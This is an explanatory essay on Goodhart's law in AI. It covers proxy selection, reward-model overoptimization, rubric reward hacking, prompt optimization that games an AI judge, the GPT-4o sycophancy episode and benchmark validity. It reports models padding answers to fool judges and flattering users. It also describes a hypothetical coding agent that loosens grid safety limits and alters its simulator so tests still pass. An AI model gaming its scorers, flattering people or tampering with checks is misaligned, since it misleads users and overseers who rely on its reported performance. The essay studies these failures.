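The rule comes from cases with a bounded goal and a thick-tailed discrepancy, and it does not describe normal distributions. When the score and the goal are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% by score average 2.40 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with 2.67 when selecting by the goal itself. Following the rule and stopping at the top 49% would give about 0.7. The rule is too cautious even for the exploit example, where it would stop at the top half although the best policy was to take the top 1 of about 50.

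A high correlation between a measure and a goal does not make it safe to select only the highest scorers. One paper simulates a recommender that suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, with a measure that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 possible recommenders, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The best recommender was worth 56,539 on the goal's scale, but the one that scored highest on the measure was worth only 986. The researchers do not present this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but the correlation alone would not have revealed the problem.

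### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

As long as goal and discrepancy are independent, selection cannot do worse on average than a random pick, because a better candidate is at least as likely to reach any given pass mark. Even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, selection loses only the gains it had made. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for goals with no upper limit. As the pass mark rises, the expected goal value returns to its starting average if the discrepancy's tail is thick and sufficiently thicker than the goal's, but grows without limit if the discrepancy's tail is thin enough.

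Some readers of the blog post that became this paper objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. Defenders of the word replied that it echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that the starting point may itself be bad, as with a model that has not yet had any safety training. The objection is still useful, because the independent model leaves out cases that end worse than they started. The exploit example ended at −5, far below a random pick, because its large discrepancies belonged to bad candidates.

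El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with this kind of dependence between the discrepancy and the goal, stricter selection can make the expected goal value fall without limit. This can happen even when the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value. Thicker tails in the discrepancies of worse candidates are enough to cause it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers dependence more generally. It also defines the outcomes by what happens to the goal as well as to the correlation, so "weak" and "strong" have slightly different meanings than in 2024, when "weak" meant a correlation near zero among the top scorers and "strong" meant a negative one.

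| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its best possible value | The goal has a thicker tail than an independent discrepancy |
| Benign | The score becomes uninformative among the winners, but the goal still approaches its best value | Goal and discrepancy are both normal |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its best value | The goal is bounded and the discrepancy is exponential |
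| Strong | The goal falls to its lowest value | The largest discrepancies belong to the worst candidates |

For normal distributions, dependence between the goal and the discrepancy matters less than one might fear. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c their covariance, which is positive when better candidates tend to be overrated. When the pass mark is high, raising it by one point adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of goal value. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is one half, as in the first example. With a = 4 and b = 1, it is 0.8 if the two are independent, 0.71 if c = 1, and a full point if c = −1. Negative covariance helps because good candidates then tend to be underrated, which makes a high score more impressive.

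Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for goals that vary more than the discrepancy. Without that condition, a + c can be negative. Selection then does harm, but the score was already negatively correlated with the goal before selection. So if the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, selection never turns a helpful measure into a harmful one.

In their second case, a strong one, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and the discrepancy has a power-law tail in which large discrepancies occur with low goal values. As the pass mark rises, the expected goal falls towards 0, and it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner. If doubling a discrepancy makes it 4 times rarer, doubling the pass mark divides the expected goal by 4; if it makes it 16 times rarer, doubling the pass mark divides the expected goal by 16. This single constructed example doesn't show how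 common such cases are, but it does show that the thickness of the tail alone isn't enough to rank measures by danger.

Even thin-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep improving the goal if the errors depend on the goal value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample in which goal values are standard normal. Candidates with values between −1 and 1 are measured with a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are measured perfectly. Under strict selection, nearly all the winners come from the middle group, so their goal values cannot exceed 1. If all candidates had the same noisy error, the winners' goal values would keep rising as selection became stricter, so measuring the best candidates more accurately makes the selection worse in this case.

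### What one would have to know about a real metric

Goodhart's law is therefore conditional. In the benign case, Strathern's sentence is literally true because the score no longer distinguishes between the winners, but people who aim at the score still get more of what they want.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that the measure omits many things people care about and the discrepancy can grow along any of them, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. The breaking point can't be worked out in advance because nobody can write the goal down. They conclude that the strong form is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimization. They are right about the breaking point, since the exploit example shows that ordinary data may reveal little about it.

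The argument that harm is therefore the default outcome is weaker. If nobody knows the tail of the distribution, we can't rule out harm, but that doesn't show harm is likely.

The theorems are limited because they mostly describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict. Under those conditions, the exploit example would be harmless, because exploits never score above 10 and a high enough pass mark leaves only honest candidates. But fewer than one honest candidate in 10²³ scores above 10, and nobody will ever search a pool that large. In practice, the number of candidates matters as much as the shape of the tail.

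Which case holds for a real metric depends on how large the discrepancy gets among the top scorers, how much better than average a candidate can be, and whether the largest discrepancies belong to bad candidates. A change in the pool can change all three. Averaging several metrics with independent errors helps only partly. It makes the typical discrepancy smaller, but as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note, the average's discrepancy still has a tail as thick as the thickest tail among the individual metrics' discrepancies.

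In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text, some random and some written by a language model. Most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one was ambiguous. A deliberate search for text with extreme scores also found only small gains. This suggests thin-tailed errors, but the researchers observed scores rather than errors, and they think independence probably fails in practice. A reader of the original blog post gave an example of why it might. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but the expert's rating of a proposal written to manipulate them would no longer be related to its quality, and such an error is nothing like random noise.

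The most useful check is probably to audit winners instead of random candidates. An evaluator can pick the top scorer from each of many pools of 10, then of 100, then of 1,000, and rescore these winners with an audit measure that isn't vulnerable to the same exploits. If the audited values stop rising as the pools grow, a larger pool wastes money, and if they fall, it yields worse winners. In the exploit example, 20 winners from pools of 1,000 would include about 13 exploits, while 100 random candidates would probably include none.

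## How training against a score drives it away from the goal

Unlike selection, training changes the model itself, so an answer that hardly ever turned up at first can become the usual one.

The main method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for what it has tried. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each one a number. The model is then adjusted so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. If four answers score 60, 60, 70 and 90, the adjustment reinforces everything about the answer that got 90, whether that is a clearer explanation or tidier headings. The procedure can't distinguish points earned by serving the goal from points earned by exploiting a discrepancy between the score and the goal. Small adjustments also add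 up. If each round raised the odds of an exploit by 10%, an exploit that began in one answer out of 10,000 would appear in more than half of them after 100 rounds.

The scorer can be a reward model, an AI judge, or an automatic check such as a software test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three lose information. A reward model reduces many people's differing preferences to one number. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. An automatic check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning scores as high as a sound derivation. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model exploits such gaps to raise its score.

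### The first careful measurements

People had often seen this kind of training go too far, but human ratings cost too much for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

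The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers plotted both against *drift*, meaning how different the model's answers had become from those of the starting model. (The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) With d for the square root of the drift, the gain in the gold score followed

d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

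The constant α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly that usefulness declines. The first formula implies that the whole gain has disappeared once the drift is 4 times what it was when the gain peaked. Under the second formula, this takes about 7.4 times the drift. The researchers chose the first formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

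Larger reward models and more comparisons made the proxy better and led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than guessing.

The fall in the gold score matters more than the gap between it and the proxy score, because ordinary noise alone would produce a gap. If goal and error were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy, as in the benign case of selection. A fall requires another cause, such as thick-tailed errors or answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

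The experiment was limited because its gold standard was itself a model. If the gold model overrated long answers, a smaller reward model that learned to do the same would have counted as accurate. The experiment therefore measured how far one model's scores diverged from another's, and the gap between the scores and what people want could have been larger. The gold model also didn't reproduce the way human raters disagree with each other and change their minds.

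### What happened with medical rubrics

A newer form of training gives each question a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "names the typical age range" or "is well organised". An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics look harder to fool than a single overall rating because anyone can read the criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout*.

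The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on medical questions, each with about 30 grading criteria. The training judge was GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 difficult health questions from a separate benchmark, with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model from a different company, costs 20 times as much per word, and played no part in the training.

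At first both scores rose, so the model with 8 billion parameters was probably getting better. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

A constant bias in either judge can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. If the stronger judge always marks answers 5 points too low, its whole curve sits 5 points lower but still peaks at the same step. If the training judge is too lenient by a fixed amount, its curve is higher but has the same shape. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the divergence and attach no meaning to the size of the gap.

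That argument covers only a *fixed* bias. If the stronger judge unfairly dislikes bullet points, and training fills the answers with bullet points, its score will fall even though the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues concede that the curves alone cannot rule this out, and they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every late answer ran until it hit the length limit. The training judge's mistakes were also nearly all in one direction. At step 600 on the medical questions, the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected 41.5% of all graded criteria, while the reverse happened with only 2.5%. This evidence makes a real decline the more likely explanation, though grades from some physicians would have helped too.

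The remedy in the paper's title is to ignore a random part of every rubric at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the score only some of the time, whereas a better answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain. Training uses the same shortened rubric for all answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

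| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria barely improved the model's best scores. It made the later decline smaller, but with half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16.4 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results on the medical questions than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer. A rival approach, which gave extra weight to the criteria that best separated one answer from another, also did worse than making no change.

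Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and the computer drops each with probability one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time. In the experiments, this gave a further 0.8 points on the medical questions and 1.5 on the science questions.

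Most of these figures come from a single training run each, and results differed by about 3 points between runs in the one setting that the researchers repeated. With a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, ignoring half the criteria gave a late average of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% with no dropout. A gain of 2 points on the medical questions could therefore be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the gain of 7 points on the science questions.

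A proxy can remain reliable even after models train against it. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewarded models when their medical predictions were close enough in meaning to a reference answer. After training, a separate judge rated 98.0% of the predictions that passed this test as correct, compared with 97.2% for models that had not trained on it. The test also rejected about four in ten correct predictions. A test that accepts hardly any wrong answers gives a model little to exploit, even if it rejects many right ones.

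### Why training sacrifices what the score leaves out

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an economic version of this problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher, for example, can drill pupils in basic skills, which a test measures, or encourage curiosity, which it does not. If an hour of either takes the teacher the same effort, any bonus for test scores, however small, gives the teacher a reason to move hours from curiosity to drilling. A more accurate test does not prevent this, because the teacher is still paid more for drilling than for encouraging curiosity.

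Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus, even when the other task is easy to measure. Their result assumes that the tasks compete for attention and that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Where one task supports the other, as when fluent arithmetic makes harder problems more interesting, paying for the supporting task can help both.

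Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a flat salary, because a model can't learn from it without a reward. The closest thing is perhaps training a model to imitate good human answers, which doesn't reward any one measured quality but also doesn't train the model to do better than the people it copies. A model doesn't get tired as a worker does, but its answers have a limited length, and a change that makes them sound more confident can easily make them less honest.

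Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a theorem about such trade-offs in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value, and give an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. In an invented example, an assistant has 12 units of effort to divide between accuracy and candour, and its value to people is the product of the two. It starts with 2 units on each and 8 unused, and its score counts only accuracy.

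| Accuracy (the score) | Candour | Unused effort | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the score helps people while there is spare effort. Once all the effort is in use, accuracy can only increase by taking effort from candour. The score rises at every step, while the worth rises and then falls, as in the measured curves, even though this example has no noise and no error in measuring accuracy. Splitting the effort evenly between accuracy and candour would have given a worth of 36.

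Under the theorem's conditions, optimising *any* incomplete objective for long enough will push people's utility as low as one likes. Resources must be limited so that attributes compete, the system must keep optimising indefinitely, and there must be no limit to how much utility people can lose from a neglected attribute. These are strong assumptions, since real training runs stop and an answer can only be so bad. If an omitted quality improves along with the score, the trade-off does not arise for that quality. The result is more useful for explaining why a nearly complete list of desirable qualities can fail than for predicting how any one system will behave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two ways to avoid this outcome. One is to stop the system from changing attributes that its objective leaves out, and the other is to let people revise the objective during optimisation.

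Very few proxies are safe to push without limit. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If a model can mix its behaviours in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant.

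Training can raise a proxy score while lowering the true value, even when the proxy ranks the individual behaviours correctly. Suppose three behaviours have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A model that shows the worst behaviour 45% of the time and the best 55% of the time averages 1.1 on both measures. If training moves it to the middle behaviour all the time, its score rises to 1.5 but its true value falls to 1. This problem disappears if the model must always show the same one of the three behaviours. Skalse and colleagues proved that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of options.

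This definition is very demanding, however. In this example, a system that maximised the proxy completely would end up with the best behaviour. A proxy is "hackable" if there is some route on which the score rises and the goal falls, whether or not training would take it.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

The same problem can occur without changing the numbers inside a model. Many developers instead have a second model rewrite the first one's *prompt*, the written instructions it receives, and keep whichever version scores best. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes one such system that reviewed contracts. The reviewing model had to find clauses that broke a company's rules and explain the fault, and an AI judge decided whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's.

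The optimising model found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so it rewrote the instructions to make every explanation open with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the reviewer's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Nobody had told the optimising model about the judge's weakness, and the new instructions broke no rule. These results come from a field report based on small sets of test cases and single runs, so the exact percentages should be given little weight, but a jump that large with no change in precision is hard to attribute to chance.

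A companion paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), compares the three methods in an exact example with five possible answers. The scorer overrates two poor answers that the starting model rarely gives. As the pool of answers grows, picking the highest-scoring one first raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A stand-in for retraining gives a similar curve that peaks at 0.67. A stand-in for prompt changes ends at 0.60, avoiding most of the damage because it allows only limited shifts. Wahi does not rank the methods by risk, because the result depends on where the scorer's mistakes lie.

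Prompts have the practical advantage that a person can read the new instructions and notice that they consist of phrases that a judge scores highly, which nobody can do with a model's parameters. But a short, innocent-looking instruction can change many answers, so it is still necessary to test what the model does with it.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The best-known case in a commercial product is one of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whatever they say. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, a few days later,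 the fuller *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI afterwards believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply, not whether the advice proved good a month later.

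Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the favourable ones. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

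The A/B tests could not have worked as an audit measure here, because they also depended on whether people liked the model in the short term. The testers' unease was vague and came from only a few people, but it did not depend on that short-term appeal.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good. The posts do not show how well the promised changes worked. They also include no training curves and no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data, so the explanation is plausible but rests on the company's own interpretation of what went wrong.

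### Remedies and where they stop working

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In the medical experiment, stopping at the peak, step 240, would have kept a score of 31.2%, close to the best score of 31.5% reached with half the criteria dropped. Rubric Dropout may therefore be useful mainly to developers who can't identify the peak. But the training score doesn't show where the peak is. Finding it takes an audit measure, which is usually expensive, and a developer who uses that measure to pick the best of 30 checkpoints has begun to select on it too. Stopping early also gives up any further improvement that training against a better metric would have allowed.

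Most developers add a penalty for drift. Training then maximises

average score − β × drift,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the curves.) The idea is sensible, since a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Yet in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* the penalty achieved no more than stopping early. For a given amount of drift, it raised the proxy score and left the gold score where it was. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

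*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, shows that a model can score enormously well by changing very few of its answers. This adds little drift, because drift measures how far the answers have changed overall. Suppose errors follow a power law that starts at 1, in which doubling a value makes it 8 times rarer. A model could answer as before 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise give an answer with an error of more than a million. Its average score would rise by about 1,500 points, while what people get from it would barely change. The drift would be 0.034, less than a fifth of the drift from simply picking the better of two answers. More extreme answers would bring more reward for less drift, so no fixed penalty on drift is strong enough.

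The penalty does work when errors are thin-tailed, and a weaker penalty then allows more real improvement. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked thin-tailed. The original model would also have produced the answers in this example only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so ordinary training would be unlikely ever to find one. The theorem shows that drift penalties are not guaranteed to work, which does not mean that they usually fail.

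A more everyday weakness is that staying close to the starting model doesn't protect against faults that are already common in it. In a second version of Wahi's example, a worthless answer makes up half of the starting model's output and scores 0.90 out of 1. Even the method that permits only limited shifts then raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true value drops from 0.31 to 0.04. Something similar could happen with flattery, which people often produce without any training.

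A third approach is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if they agree. This helps against mistakes that only one of them makes, but reward models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. When all of them overrate long or confident answers, their agreement means little. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles did better when their models differed starting from the earliest stage of training, not just in the last one, but that all the models still shared some errors.

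The economist Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that developers should keep preferences out of training where possible. They would train a scoring model to estimate, say, the probability that an answer is acceptable, and decide separately how cautious to be. A company that tightens its safety standards could then change a threshold instead of retraining. Building preferences into the model that writes the answers can amplify any error in the reward, although Gans finds it worthwhile when the goal is stable and the reward matches it. Separating the estimate from the decision makes a poor choice easier to reverse, but the estimated probabilities may still be wrong, and a system that uses them to pick the best of many answers is still selecting on a proxy.

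### Is a proxy useful only to a limited agent?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalize the rise and fall of these curves into what they call Goldilocks' Law: a system with modest abilities can do some good by pursuing an imperfect objective, but a sufficiently capable one will bring about a catastrophe by pursuing the same objective. Their example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts a line down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, steps that an incompetent agent could not have managed.

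The argument rests on a lower bound for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, even a capable agent can bring about any given outcome only one time in a billion, and the agent should end up somewhere safe at least half the time. Picking out safe outcomes takes about 4 bits. The objective also has to cover the cases in which the first safe outcome, or the first million, turns out to be impossible, which multiplies the 4 bits by a billion and brings the total to about half a gigabyte.

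That is a lot to write by hand, but much less than the data developers already use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues believe the real figure is astronomically larger, because safe outcomes are far rarer than one in 1,000 and describing a single outcome could take terabytes. They may be right, but the theorem gives no figures for the real world, so the conclusion depends on those estimates.

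The result also depends on an assumption that seems wrong for human values. The main theorem assumes that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, but people who learn that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another city would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But they still treat the groups as independent of each other, which excludes most of what makes preferences learnable. They leave other forms of generalisation to later work.

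The hopeful half of the law states that for any amount of information, however small, at least one proxy at some level of optimisation will do better than an agent that knows nothing. It does not establish that a given proxy has a safe range of optimisation, or how to find it.

Experiments offer a limited test of whether a model's ability matters, if size is a rough guide to ability. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift, and the gap between its gold score and the score it was trained on was almost the same. The rubric experiments show no steady trend with size either. The science score fell from its best value to its late average by 16 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 22 for the one with 4 billion and 17 for the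 one with 8 billion. Over this range, the strength of the optimization mattered more than the model's ability. All of these models are much smaller than those now in commercial use, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that could rewrite its own tests.

The claim that only a limited agent can use a proxy safely is too broad, because it looks false for some goals. If someone wants a valid proof of a particular theorem and a reliable program checks every line, the score leaves out almost nothing, and a more capable system is more likely to succeed. The proxy is no longer safe if the system can tamper with the checker, or if people wanted an explanation as well as a proof. The claim is more plausible for open-ended objectives about the state of the world, the kind Marklund and colleagues had in mind.

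Their theorems assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance. They suggest that revising it during use might be an alternative to limiting capability, but leave open when that would avert a catastrophe. Revision was also one of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed. It works only if someone notices the fault in time. With GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed only after it had released the update to the public.

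## What benchmarks measure, and what competition does to them

OpenAI's evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o update looked good partly because none of them measured flattery. Most of what the public hears about a new model comes from benchmark scores, which can mislead in the same way if the questions miss something people care about. Competition makes the problem worse because companies have much to gain from a high score.

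### Four kinds of evidence about one benchmark

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable", because the passage gives no information about strength. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right.

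Four of the aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach list bear on whether BBQ accuracy measures bias, including content validity and predictive validity. On content validity, BBQ covers the assumptions a model makes when a short passage leaves something out, but not how the model would rank job applicants or write a reference. To test predictive validity, someone could have several models sort real job applications and see whether the ones with better BBQ scores treat men and women more equally.

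BBQ has convergent validity if it ranks models in much the same order as other bias benchmarks do, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with benchmarks of other things. Researchers can check both using scores alone. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or reasoning, and measured how similarly each pair ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

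BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because a model can answer "John" to the gym question either out of prejudice or because it is bad at working out what a passage implies, and a model that reasons better avoids the mistake in either case. The form of the test also mattered. Scores on gender questions tended to correlate more with scores on race questions from the same benchmark than with scores on gender questions from a different one.

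This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model. A company could raise that score by improving the model's reasoning, but the model might be as prejudiced as before in a task that has no "not answerable" option. Other benchmarks did better in the same check. Scores on OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed far more with scores on other benchmarks of excessive refusal than with those on any benchmark of ability.

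### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmarks have been checked even this much. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts, and a language model and then human reviewers narrowed these to the 445. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers, recording what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

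Of the 445 papers, about 41% gave a widely agreed definition of what they were measuring, 37% gave one that the reviewers judged to be contested, and 22% gave none. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks resembled real programming counted as evidence. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

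People disagree about what makes a model harmless, but a benchmark that states one definition is more useful than one that leaves readers to guess. The first of the review's eight recommendations is therefore to define what the benchmark measures. Designers should also keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose questions that represent the whole task, and disclose the limits of any material they reuse. If a benchmark takes its questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores won't predict how models cope with awkward numbers. The other recommendations are to prepare for questions leaking into training data, to compare models statistically, to study the mistakes that models make, and to argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

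Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. They consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", because the answers also depend on reading comprehension and arithmetic, and its designers did not analyse the models' errors.

The review covers what designers wrote about their benchmarks, but the presence or length of a written justification is only a rough guide to whether a benchmark works. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and its coverage ends in 2024.

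Benchmarks for *agents*, models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps, have since become more important, and some have had worse faults. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks, because some of the requests were meant to be impossible and leaving the bookings unchanged counted as a success. A model that scores 40% on such a test may therefore have done almost nothing useful.

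### Why no benchmark is general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues object to treating any benchmark, even a well-defined one, as a measure of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He finds a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a final door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

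When Raji and colleagues published their paper in 2021, researchers were using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to measure progress in "visual understanding", and GLUE, a set of text exercises, to measure "language understanding". Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is a particular set of data with a particular scoring rule. The data are finite and reflect the setting in which someone collected them, so a benchmark with more questions still covers only part of the world. They object to conclusions that go far beyond the tasks on the test, but they don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

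A defender might reply that models have something like a general ability, which any sufficiently varied benchmark will pick up. The analysis by Desai and colleagues gives this some support. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the 53 models so similarly that a single ability score per model predicted the models' answers about as well as separate knowledge and reasoning scores did. A company that announces gains in both may therefore be reporting much the same improvement twice.

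But the agreement has other explanations. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to improve at many unrelated things. Shared scoring methods also make benchmarks agree. In this analysis, whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of how well their rankings agreed than whether they covered the same concept. Even if a general ability exists, the evidence for it concerns how models rank. It doesn't follow that a model scoring 90% on "language understanding" understands 90% of language, so Raji and colleagues are still right about the label.

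### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Overlap between benchmarks is more worrying when one of them is meant to measure safety. Ren and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. If so, a company could train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and truthfully report a better safety score.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Scores on these benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability scores, in some cases negatively, than with one another. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that safety work succeeded. To show that it did, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability. The correlation alone doesn't show that the benchmarks are invalid, because a more capable model may really be safer in some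 respects, for example if it understands instructions better.

Refusal is an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often tended to do worse on benchmarks of harmless requests, because they refused those more often too. Publishing both scores is therefore more informative than publishing either alone, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests and fail completely on harmless ones.

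Benchmarks of the same safety concept often gave conflicting results too. Because "safety" may cover several properties that don't vary together, Desai and colleagues don't attribute the conflict to poorly constructed benchmarks.

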